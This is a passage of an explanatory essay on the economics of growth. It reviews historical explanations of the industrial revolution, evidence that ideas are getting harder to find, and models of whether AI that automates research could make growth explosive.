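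Literacy, by contrast, did not predict which cities would grow, although soldiers from more literate areas were taller, which suggests that people there were better fed. Specialised knowledge may have helped in industries where inventors were taking out many patents. In a survey of more than 14,000 French firms from 1839 to 1847, firms in these industries paid higher wages, a sign of higher productivity, in areas with many subscribers, but firms in traditional industries did not.

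Wealth alone does not seem to explain the pattern, although subscribers were often wealthy. Cities with many noble families grew faster only if they also had many subscribers, and total book sales did not predict growth. Because the edition appeared only in 1777–79, early industrial growth might have created demand for the *Encyclopédie*. To check this, Squicciarini and Voigtländer used scientific societies founded before 1750 and got similar results. They do not claim that the books made cities grow, or that scientific knowledge was a fundamental cause. Something else about these cities may have attracted educated people and later helped industry. The study shows a correlation, and it concerns the adoption of new technology more than its invention. French entrepreneurs still needed people who could make the machines work, and more than 10,000 English artisans worked in France in the early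 nineteenth century.

### The language of progress and the price of a letter

Mokyr also argues that people had to believe progress was possible. *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress* (Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues, 2026) looked for this belief in the language of 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. It found that scientific and religious language began to separate in the mid-eighteenth century. Works that used industrial language became more oriented towards progress from the eighteenth century, especially where they combined science with political economy.

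A belief that caused industrialisation should have come before it. In a draft from two years earlier, based on 173,031 works, Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2024) had dated both changes to the seventeenth century. The revised dates are later, which leaves less time between the change in language and the start of industrialisation. They also fall well after 1600, when English productivity most likely began to grow, according to Bouscasse and colleagues. Writers may have become optimistic because they could see things improving. Printed books also reflect the views of the small part of the population that wrote and published. The study therefore describes how ideas changed, but it cannot show that these ideas caused the industrial revolution.

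The evidence on contact between inventors comes closer to an experiment. Until 1840 the price of sending a letter in Britain depended on distance, and a letter from London to Edinburgh cost more than twelve pence. The Uniform Penny Post then cut the price to one penny for any distance, which saved scientists at opposite ends of the country much more than those in neighbouring towns. In *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues used these differences to study patents for new technology and citations in the *Philosophical Transactions*, the journal Oldenburg had founded. They conclude that cheaper letters increased both the exchange of scientific knowledge and invention.

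The government did not set the size of each price cut according to how inventive a place was, so this study has the strongest causal design of the group. However, railways were spreading in the same years and also made contact between distant places easier. The reform also came long after Watt, so it can show that contact sped up invention in an already industrialising economy, but not that contact started the process.

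### High wages and cheap coal

Robert Allen argues in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that British labour was expensive and coal was cheap, so a machine that saved labour and burned coal was worth developing in Britain and hardly anywhere else.

Suppose a machine saves 100 days of labour a year and costs 800 pence a year in fuel and upkeep. If a day's labour costs 12 pence, the owner saves 1,200 pence in wages and is 400 pence better off. If a day's labour costs 6 pence, the owner saves only 600 pence and loses 200 pence a year, so nobody has a reason to invent the machine, however good the local scientists are.

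Allen's argument depends on British wages having been high, which is disputed. Judy Stephenson (2018) examined the accounts of London building contractors and found that the wage figures historians had used were what contractors charged their customers, and that the workers received 20 to 30 percent less. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider (2019) found that hand spinners, whom the early textile machines replaced, earned very little. If they are right, it is hard to explain the spinning machines by a wish to save on expensive labour. Allen has defended his figures against both criticisms.

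The county comparison is also evidence against Allen's theory, since textile manufacturing grew in the low-wage north while the high-wage south lost its industry. Northern wages rose by 80 to 90 percent between the 1760s and the 1830s, so high wages there look more like a result of industrialisation than its cause. But Allen's theory is about differences between countries, and wages in Lancashire could have been low for England and still high by French standards. Kelly and colleagues reply that English workers were better fed and produced more per day, so their labour was not more expensive relative to what they produced. They add that the most skilled workers earned less in England than in France, which is why some emigrated.

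Early spinning machines depended little on coal, because they needed little power and mostly got it from water. In 1800 steam drove at most a quarter of cotton spinning in Lancashire. Allen's argument works better for the steam engine, which at first made sense only where coal was almost free.

Price differences can explain why people developed a wasteful steam engine at British coal mines and not in France, but not why it kept improving. Allen's own account describes a feedback process that began where prices were favourable. British engineers gained experience with the engine and reduced its fuel consumption until it became profitable in countries with more expensive coal and cheaper labour. Expensive coal also encouraged improvements within Britain. The Cornish tin and copper mines, which had to bring in coal by sea, became important customers for Watt's engine because it used less coal.

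### Coal, colonies and slavery

Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the Yangzi delta, the richest part of China, was about as prosperous as England until the second half of the eighteenth century. Both were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. Britain escaped this shortage because it had accessible coal and could import the products of American land. By his estimate, replacing American cotton with British wool in 1830 would have taken over 23 million acres of pasture, more than all the farmland in Britain.

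Broadberry, Guan and Li (2018) estimated Chinese output and found that by the mid-eighteenth century China was already too far behind the leading European economies for even the Yangzi delta to have matched them. If so, Britain had a lead before most of the American cotton arrived. The argument about land does not depend on when Britain took the lead. The loop is stronger where land matters less, so relief from the land shortage could have kept it from stalling in Britain. Without continuing invention, though, that relief would have let the economy expand only once. Spain had an American empire for three centuries without an industrial revolution.

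Enslaved people produced much of what Britain imported from the Americas. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that profits from slavery helped finance British industry. Heblich, Redding and Voth (2022), in *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution*, tested a version of this claim with records of the compensation the government paid slaveholders after abolition in the 1830s. They found that areas of Britain where slaveholders lived had become less agricultural than other areas and had more cotton mills nearby.

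Rich industrial areas might have had more money to invest in plantations, so Heblich and colleagues used the weather on slave voyages to find differences in slave wealth that local industry could not have caused. When bad weather lengthened a crossing, more captives died, the traders made less money, and their families were less likely to remain in the business. The weather at sea had nothing to do with conditions in the traders' home towns. Using a model fitted to these data, they estimate that slave wealth made British national income about 3.5 percent higher in the 1830s, and raised income much more in the areas most involved.

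This effect is too small to explain the industrial revolution alone, but it is a substantial gain from one kind of investment, and it helps to explain which parts of Britain industrialised. The estimate leaves out part of slavery's contribution to industry. It covers the wealth of British slaveholders, but by the 1830s most of the cotton in Lancashire's mills came from the United States, where enslaved people grew it for American owners. The model also treats slavery as a source of capital, so it omits any inventions people made because cheap cotton had given them a large industry to improve.

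## Why growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century

Growth no longer died out after the industrial revolution, but it stopped speeding up during the twentieth century. In the United States, which by then had the most advanced technology, income per person has grown fairly steadily since about 1870. Jones finds that a rate of 2 percent a year fits the record remarkably well, although growth was faster in some decades and slower in others. If Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for B still held, an economy that became eight times as large would grow about three times as fast. American output has grown far more than eightfold since 1870 without any such increase in its growth rate. The growth rate of world population peaked in 1968 and has been falling since.

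### More output without more researchers

After the demographic transition, extra output raised incomes instead of population, so it no longer supplied more inventors. Machines did some of the work that a larger population would have done, but they couldn't design better machines.

In many countries women now have too few children to keep the population constant, which takes slightly more than two each. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, cites United Nations figures from 2019 of 1.8 children per woman in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.3 in Italy and Spain.

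A richer country can spend more on research, but this does not restore the link. If income per person doubles, the research budget can double, but researchers' salaries roughly double too, so the money pays for about the same number of people. The number of researchers can then grow only if the population grows or a larger share of people do research.

The share of people doing research rose sharply in the twentieth century. American research effort grew about 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, or 4.3 percent a year, twice as fast as world population grew even at its peak. So the demographic transition can't be the whole explanation for why growth stopped accelerating. If each researcher had kept adding as much to the growth rate, technology would have been improving 23 times as fast by the early 2000s as in the 1930s.

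### How much harder ideas have become to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much less each researcher adds than before. They divided a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it and called the result research productivity. To count researchers, they divided research spending by the average income of men with a university degree. If that average is 50,000 dollars, a laboratory that spends 10 million dollars counts as 200 researchers, even if it spends part of the money on equipment.

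They measured progress in the whole economy by the growth of total factor productivity, in crops by the growth in yield per acre, and in drugs by the number of new approvals. For diseases they counted years of life saved, because life expectancy has risen by a steady number of years per decade, not by a steady percentage, and they used publications to measure research effort.

| Field | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
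|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s to 2000s | × 23 | ÷ 41 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | × 18 | ÷ 18 |
| Corn, research on seeds only | 1969–2009 | × 23 | ÷ 52 |
| Corn, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | × 5.3 | ÷ 12 |
| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | × 1.7 | × 1.7 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | × 9 | ÷ 5 |
| Breast cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | × 16 | ÷ 23 |

In the best-known case, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years throughout the period, but by the end this took 18 times as many researchers as at the start. The figure ranges from 8 to 26 depending on how one counts spending by firms that also make other things. The version published in 2020 repeats the 18-fold figure and reaches the same general conclusion.

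The decline was not universal. Cotton research became more productive on the broader measure. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and less productive after that, which suggests that ideas in a young field can get easier to find for a while.

Bloom and colleagues had to measure research productivity both for individual products and for the whole economy. In data on the whole economy alone, it could appear to fall just because a growing number of researchers were spread over more products, even if each product was as easy to improve as ever. Data on individual products alone might miss growth from entirely new ones, such as electric power after steam. They found that research productivity fell at both levels. They could not rule out that research into new kinds of product is as productive as ever and has merely failed to expand, though they consider this unlikely.

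### What it takes to keep growth constant

For the whole economy, research productivity fell by half about every 13 years. To keep growth constant, research effort would have had to double every 13 years, or grow by about 5.5 percent a year. At that rate, it would become 14 times as large in 50 years and about 200 times as large in a century. Actual effort grew more slowly, and productivity growth fell to a little over half of its 1930s level.

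Suppose 1 percent of workers do research and the workforce grows by 1 percent a year. For research effort to grow by 5.5 percent a year, the share of workers who do research has to rise by about 4.4 percent a year. At that rate, every worker would be a researcher after 106 years.

The 13 years are not a law of nature, however, because the difficulty depends on how far technology has advanced. Bloom and colleagues describe this with the equation

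research productivity = α · A^(−β)

where A is the level of technology, α is a constant and β measures how quickly research gets harder. Technology improved by about 1.5 percent a year while research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year, which gives a β of 3.4. If progress slows, research also gets harder more slowly. With β at 3.4 and a constant number of researchers, growth of 1.5 percent a year would fall by half in about 20 years and to roughly a quarter of a percent after a century, but it would never quite stop.

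In the equation for new ideas, the knowledge exponent φ equals 1 − β. The draft's estimate of β gives a φ of about −2.4. Jones puts β at about 3 and gets a φ of −2. If researchers duplicate some of one another's work, so that λ is 3/4, β is about 2 and φ is about −1.

For chips, β is only 0.2 and φ is 0.8. Research productivity fell quickly because chips improved so fast, by 35 percent a year, not because each improvement made the next one much harder. A chip in 2014 had about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so each researcher was adding far more transistors than the engineers of 1971 had, even though the percentage increase per researcher was much smaller. Earlier discoveries clearly helped later research, but with φ below 1 they could not sustain 35 percent growth without more researchers.

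It is less certain than a φ of −2 suggests that earlier ideas hinder research in the economy as a whole, because the estimate uses total factor productivity to stand for the stock of ideas, which nobody can count directly. If doubling the stock of ideas raised productivity by only 19 percent, the same data would give a φ of about +0.15, which would mean that earlier ideas help research. Under either assumption φ is below 1, so a constant number of researchers cannot sustain a constant growth rate.

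Ideas may have been getting harder to find long before the twentieth century. The Progress Forum post *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that people also get better at finding ideas, and that over most of history this improvement outweighed the rising difficulty. Before the demographic transition, the number of potential inventors grew without anyone planning it, whereas twentieth-century governments and firms had to recruit researchers.

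Research has probably become harder partly because researchers have more to learn before they can add anything. Bloom and colleagues cite a 2009 study by the economist Benjamin Jones, which found that inventors were increasingly older when they first took out a patent and worked in larger teams. Similarly, participants in the totem-pole experiment who inherited more knowledge had less time left to invent.

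### Is the decline a matter of measurement?

Some crop scientists develop plants that need less pesticide or survive drought, and this work hardly shows up in an average harvest. According to What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, this is a fair objection, but the effect is probably too small to explain the figures for corn. For that, the share of research aimed at higher yields would have had to fall by 83 to 95 percent.

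Another objection is that percentages can make a steady rate of invention look like a slowdown. A cook who invents one recipe a year adds 10 percent to a collection of 10 recipes but 1 percent to a collection of 100, though inventing recipes has not become harder. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the percentage standard for a similar reason, and Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But researchers today also have better equipment than their predecessors, and in many growth models that is enough for the same number of people to keep the growth rate constant. The medical results do not use percentages, and there the number of new drugs a year per researcher still fell fivefold. The percentage rate is also the relevant measure of whether growth accelerates.

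The cases might also be unusual, so Bloom and colleagues examined publicly traded American firms, using growth in sales, employment or market value as a rough measure of innovation. Research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of them. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reports similar results for firms in Germany and a steeper fall in China. In Japanese manufacturing, research productivity rose in some industries and fell in others, with no statistically significant fall overall.

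Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious doubt in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. Growth depends on what happens to an idea after someone has it. Farmers may not buy a better seed, for example. Fort and colleagues followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that firms get more patents from the same research than they used to. When a firm's patents grow, its output per worker still tends to grow too, but the part of this growth that patents do not explain has declined.

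According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which describes an earlier draft, the average firm's patents per dollar of research spending rose by half after 1977, though the figures vary too much to be sure of an increase. The number of breakthrough patents per dollar tripled, where a breakthrough is a patent whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. The essay blames markets in which less productive firms have gained ground on more productive ones.

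*The Rising Returns to R&D* likewise found that research by American manufacturers raised their productivity more in recent years than in the 1970s, but that the results became obsolete faster as rivals overtook them. Faster obsolescence could help explain why firms gain from research while economic growth does not speed up.

These results weaken the claim that researchers have run short of ideas, but a patent doesn't represent a fixed amount of progress. Firms can divide one invention into several patents or patent more of what they find. Of the 41-fold fall in research productivity for the whole economy, only a factor of 1.7 came between the 1980s and the 2000s. Most of the rest came before the patent data begin, so problems in recent markets can't explain it. An idea that nobody adopts also contributes little to the feedback loop, since it raises neither output nor the resources for further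 research.

### Have papers and patents become less disruptive?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become less disruptive, meaning that they less often turned later work in a new direction. They used an index based on who cites what:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later works that cite a paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. If five works cite only the paper, three cite both and two cite only the references, the CD index is 0.2. The index is 1 if the paper completely replaces its predecessors, and −1 if every work that cites the paper also cites its predecessors.

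A paper without references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because B and R are then zero. An ordinary paper whose references are missing from the database therefore appears highly disruptive. If such gaps are more common for old papers, average disruptiveness will appear to fall over time. Holst and colleagues argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that missing references produced the reported decline in this way. When they removed all works with a score of exactly 1, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank notably for patents.

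Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that a fifth of the critics' sample was not research. That fifth included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*, none of which one would expect to cite anything. Holst and colleagues had checked 100 papers that their database listed without references and found that 93 had them. Park and colleagues found 48 of those 100 papers in the database they had used for their original study, and it had recorded the references correctly for 45 of the 48.

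Park and colleagues then left out all works without references and still found a decline of about 16 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. The critics' own statistical model also shows a significant decline. Park and colleagues are defending their own finding, but the result from the critics' model is hard to dismiss because it doesn't depend on whose data one prefers.

Even so, the index is weak evidence about the value of φ. It measures citation habits, and its average can fall when people publish more routine papers, even if the number of breakthroughs doesn't fall. Park and colleagues mention studies in which disruptiveness rose in young or fast-moving fields, such as AI and fetal surgery. This resembles the early rise in the productivity of cancer research.

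### If the population shrinks

Growth has lasted this long partly because of changes that cannot continue forever. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) argues that the United States has grown well above its long-run rate for more than 50 years, thanks to more education, better use of people's talents and a rising share of research in the world economy. Once these changes end, growth depends on population.

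In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones works out that if population falls at a constant rate, income approaches a ceiling. With a constant population, income would rise without limit, though more and more slowly. If the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, all future research adds up to only 100 years of work by today's number of researchers. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, after a book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson.

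The ceiling on income per person depends on φ. Suppose that technology initially grows by 1 percent a year and population shrinks by 1 percent a year. With β at 3 and λ at 1, income per person ends up about 60 percent higher than today. With β at 2 and λ at 3/4, it ends up almost 90 percent higher. If ideas did not get harder to find, the gain would be 170 percent. Growth lasts longer and the ceiling is higher if population falls more slowly, but with β at 3 and λ at 1, even a decline of half a percent a year leaves people less than twice as rich as they are now.

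These figures assume that population will shrink forever, which no one can know. Jones notes that birth rates might recover as the position of women in society improves, or as groups with large families become a larger share of the population. He also thinks the world has missed many talented researchers because China and India were poor and because barriers discouraged women from inventing. Recruiting such people could sustain growth for a long time, but only until everyone with a talent for research is doing it. After that, sustaining growth with a shrinking population would require a substitute for human researchers.

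## Growth models in which AI does the research

Some economists think growth would accelerate again if AI systems could substitute for human researchers. They argue that growth accelerated while extra output led to extra people, some of whom had ideas. Then birth rates fell, and more output no longer meant more researchers. They expect AI systems to eventually be able to do researchers' work. Since output can buy the computers that run these systems, more output would then mean more research again.

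Garfinkel's doubts about growth before 1500 weaken the first premise, but the argument does not need that premise. It depends on whether extra computers would add enough research to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Modern data are more direct evidence on this than estimates of ancient populations.

In his 2021 essay *The Duplicator*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, illustrated the argument by imagining a machine that instantly copies people, along with their skills and memories. A laboratory with one outstanding chemist could have a hundred the next day, without waiting decades for children to grow up and study. The copies would need food, housing and equipment, so a richer economy could support more of them, and some would work on making it richer still. Karnofsky thought AI that could do everything the copies could would have a similar effect.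 The software is nonrival, but every running copy needs computing power, so the number of AI researchers depends on the supply of chips.

### What the equation for new ideas implies

In the equation for new ideas, dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ, L is the number of people looking for ideas. Now let L be the number of AI researchers, and suppose that the economy spends a constant share of its output on them, at a constant price. L is then proportional to output. If output is in turn proportional to A^γ, growth accelerates under the same condition as in the Malthusian economy:

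γλ + φ > 1

Here, however, γ measures how many more machines, instead of people, a better technology pays for.

The value of γ depends on what machines can do besides research. Suppose they do all the research, while people still do all the other work using ordinary capital. A standard production function is then Y = A · K^(1/3) · N^(2/3), where K is capital and N is the number of workers. If capital grows in step with output, doubling A multiplies output by 2.8 with the same workforce, so γ is 1.5. Now suppose that machines also do all the work in production, including building more machines. Only land and other natural resources then limit output. If these account for 10 percent of costs, γ is 10.

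| Who does the research | Who makes everything else | γ | Growth accelerates if φ is above (with λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | People | 0 | 1 |
| Machines | People | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Machines | Machines | 10 | −9 |

Estimates of φ for the whole American economy are around −2. At that value, automating only research would raise growth for a while without making it accelerate indefinitely, but automating all work would make it accelerate. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude in their literature review that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, while automating research alone might not.

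However, the price of an AI researcher has fallen. Chips and algorithms have improved much faster than most other products, so the same spending buys more research every year. This makes acceleration easier, so more recent models treat software, chips and the rest of the economy separately.

### Davidson's report and later reviews

Davidson was the first to make this argument in full, in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He concluded that gross world product could plausibly grow by more than 30 percent a year before 2100, but that this was far from certain.

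Davidson considered several objections: growth in the richest countries has been steady for 150 years, no economy at the technological frontier has sustained growth near 30 percent a year, ideas get harder to find, and a few tasks that machines can't do might hold back everything else. He gave the steady growth little weight, because his theory also predicts it for an economy in which more output no longer leads to more researchers.

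In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They found such growth plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but did not think anyone could be confident of it. The questions they left open included the effects of regulation and physical bottlenecks. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built a simulation called GATE. In GATE, investment in chips and algorithms determines which tasks AI can do, automation raises output, and firms decide how much of this output to invest in the next round. Users choose the assumptions, so the simulation is more useful for comparing scenarios than for forecasting.

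### Software, chips and the whole economy

The feedback loop could run through software alone. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how AI systems that get better and faster at AI research enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds still better systems. This could happen quickly because it doesn't require building factories. But the number of chips stays fixed, and the AI researchers have to share them with the experiments and training runs their work requires. Training data could also run short.

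If AI also improves and manufactures chips, computing power is no longer fixed. Past chip research is encouraging, with a φ of about 0.8 in the data from Bloom and colleagues. New chips still need factories, specialised machines and electricity, so each round of improvement takes longer than a change in software.

The widest loop includes the whole economy. AI raises output in many industries, and the extra output pays for more chips, power stations and research of every kind. This loop works only if AI is useful well outside computing, including in physical work, and limits on land, energy and materials eventually constrain it.

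In *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, the research organisation Forethought estimates the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. The slower loops have the higher estimates. These numbers are judgements, but the order makes sense because a firm can double its chip output by building a second identical factory, while repeating a discovery adds nothing.

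Davidson, Halperin and colleagues combined these loops in one model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). Each sector's research benefits from progress in the others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. A loop too weak to cause explosive growth by itself can therefore still contribute to it in combination with the others.

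### How strong the loop inside AI research has to be

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine AI research in more detail in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They build up a series of models to work out when AI progress would enter self-sustaining acceleration, meaning it would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and chips stayed the same.

The simplest model applies Jones's equation to algorithms. A now stands for algorithmic efficiency, so it doubles when a new method halves the computing power needed to train an equally capable system. By one measure, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress accelerates only if φ is above 1, and estimates of φ from past software progress are below 1.

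The next model lets AI help with the research. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms faster. Let a be the percentage increase in capability from a 1 percent increase in algorithmic efficiency, and c the percentage increase in the rate of discovery from a 1 percent increase in capability. Progress then accelerates if

φ + a·c > 1

If φ is 0.4 and a is 1, for example, acceleration requires c to be above 0.6. A laboratory that still employs people could meet this condition, and a fully automated one could fail to if the difficulty of finding ideas rises fast enough. In this model, a machine able to design better machines might not cause an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would.

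In other models, a loop that has started to accelerate might stop. The value of c can fall if AI researchers become plentiful while human judgement, data or chips for experiments remain scarce. AI might also speed up only part of the work. If training depends on two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one almost free, the total cost nearly halves and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

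AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most other jobs. A computer can quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster, which makes this skill easier to train than one like managing a hospital. AI research would then accelerate with little effect on the economy.

The last model adds the money that more capable AI earns, which pays for chips and data. Three effects now count towards the threshold of 1: the loop through algorithms, spending on training and data, and spending on chips for research. This spending doesn't require the whole economy to grow first, because the revenue of a single AI company can finance it.

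### A first estimate

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues left out the economic loop and rewrote the rest as a product of three terms:

(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. The paper estimates that both have roughly tripled each year, so this term is 1. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The third term is about 6.5, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to that score.

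The remaining term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 15 percent. Tripling efficiency adds 7 points, and those 7 points would have to triple research effort, because tripling efficiency has so far taken three times the effort. AI would then be supplying all the growth in research effort that laboratories now get by hiring people and buying chips.

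The paper takes its actual figure from a survey in which engineers at the AI company Anthropic said that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its early-2025 model, when the productivity benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded. Self-sustaining acceleration would have required roughly a tenfold gain, so the paper concludes that the loop is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

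The survey figure is probably too high, and it covers engineering tasks, which are only part of research. But an average over the whole period understates the effect of the latest models if each point now helps more than it used to.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to tenfold a year for all the steps of building a model combined. If efficiency grew tenfold while research inputs only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below their estimate of 9 percent. The conclusion that the loop is still too weak therefore depends on the estimate used. In a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid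 acceleration.

### Tasks that machines cannot do

The main objection to explosive growth is that tasks machines can't do will hold back the rest. Suppose AI instantly does 90 days' worth of the work in a 100-day research project, but the other 10 days consist of steps that have to follow one another, such as growing cells and then treating them. The project now takes 10 days, which is ten times as fast, and no further improvement in the AI can shorten it. Most of the gain comes early. An AI that did its part only ten times as fast as people would cut the project to 19 days, a speed-up of 5.3 times.

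A laboratory could run a thousand such projects side by side and get far more than ten times as many results. But a project that builds on another's result has to wait for it, so a long chain of discoveries would still proceed at most ten times as fast.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a more general formula. If machines become infinitely productive at some tasks, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

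(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is these tasks' initial share of costs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential and output stays finite.

| Share of costs automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | × 1.2 | × 1.5 | × 3.4 |
| 90 percent | × 2.7 | × 10 | × 1,000 |
| 99 percent | × 7.2 | × 100 | × 1,000,000 |

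The project with 10 unavoidable days corresponds to a σ of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti assume 0.3 and cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for how easily capital replaces labour in American industry. Nobody knows whether the tasks in a research laboratory have a similar σ, and the results in the table depend heavily on it. The formula also keeps the same people on the remaining tasks. Output would rise further if workers whose jobs had been automated could help with those tasks.

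*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives an everyday example of such a bottleneck. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. Bottlenecks can be more severe in some fields than in others. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on research, from cancer drugs to software design, depends on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are.

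### When the bottlenecks are automated too

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had already analysed such bottlenecks in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They found that growth could stay steady even as automation continued, because the economy would depend more and more on the tasks that are hard to improve. They also found that growth could become explosive if AI took over every task in both production and research.

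People who expect explosive growth reply that machines will keep taking over human tasks. With σ at 0.5, going from 90 to 99 percent automation raises the ceiling from tenfold to a hundredfold. If machines took over half of the remaining tasks every five years, the ceiling would double every five years, or grow by about 15 percent a year. That rate is very fast but constant. Growth would accelerate only if each halving took less time than the one before.

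In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including some in research. In one simulation, machines continue to improve as they have in American business generally, and annual growth rises only from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then reaches 6 percent by 2030 and almost 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060. If 3 percent of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people get better at those tasks.

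These simulations rely on a weak measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far each had been automated at different dates. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people in American business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Their paper is also a preliminary version. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come sooner than they assume, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

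The model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues produces much faster growth. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, their summary for general readers, reports that automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and that automating 8 percent would double the long-run growth rate. In one simulation with all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere automated, output becomes infinite within six years.

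Much of the difference from Jones and Tonetti comes from σ. Davidson and colleagues set it to 1 in these calculations, which removes the bottlenecks. With that value, if machines do a fifth of the work and become 1,000 times as productive at it, output rises fourfold and keeps rising as long as the machines improve. With σ at 0.5, the same change raises output by just under 25 percent, and further improvement in the machines could add almost nothing. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks are important, but they show that growth can still become explosive if machines take over new tasks fast enough, and that this may take decades if the loops are only just strong enough.

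Although their headline numbers differ, both groups' models allow explosive growth, and in both it depends on how fast machines take over the tasks people still do. History gives some support to each side. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth since then. Firms kept automating the tasks that were bottlenecks, and growth stayed roughly constant rather than accelerating.

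### Can computing power replace people and experiments?

Experiments are probably the most important bottleneck for a loop in software alone. Researchers often can't tell whether a new training method works until they try it, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If AI added a million researchers but no chips, most of those researchers might spend their time waiting for results, unless they could get more out of each experiment.

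In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in relative prices to try to measure how far researchers and computing power for experiments can replace each other. In one version of their model, the two were good substitutes, so extra AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In another, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, they were complements, so a shortage of chips would hold research back. Whitfill and Wu could not tell from the data which version was right.

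An experiment by METR also offers some evidence on whether spending more on AI researchers can replace human ones. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars, whereas spending on human labour kept producing improvements. The experiment covered only one task, and the published curve comes from a single run.

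The result is consistent with a doubt raised in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Simple models count researchers only by how much work they do, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible and distinguishes between the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it does per chip. Running more copies improves only the second, so it doesn't help with a task that none of the copies can do.

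A shortage of chips could also limit what better algorithms achieve. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that many past improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. If all improvements follow this pattern, researchers with a fixed number of chips will eventually find methods that need more chips than they have. But laboratories had little reason to look for methods that suit small runs while their supply of chips was growing fast. AIs doing research with few chips might find such methods.

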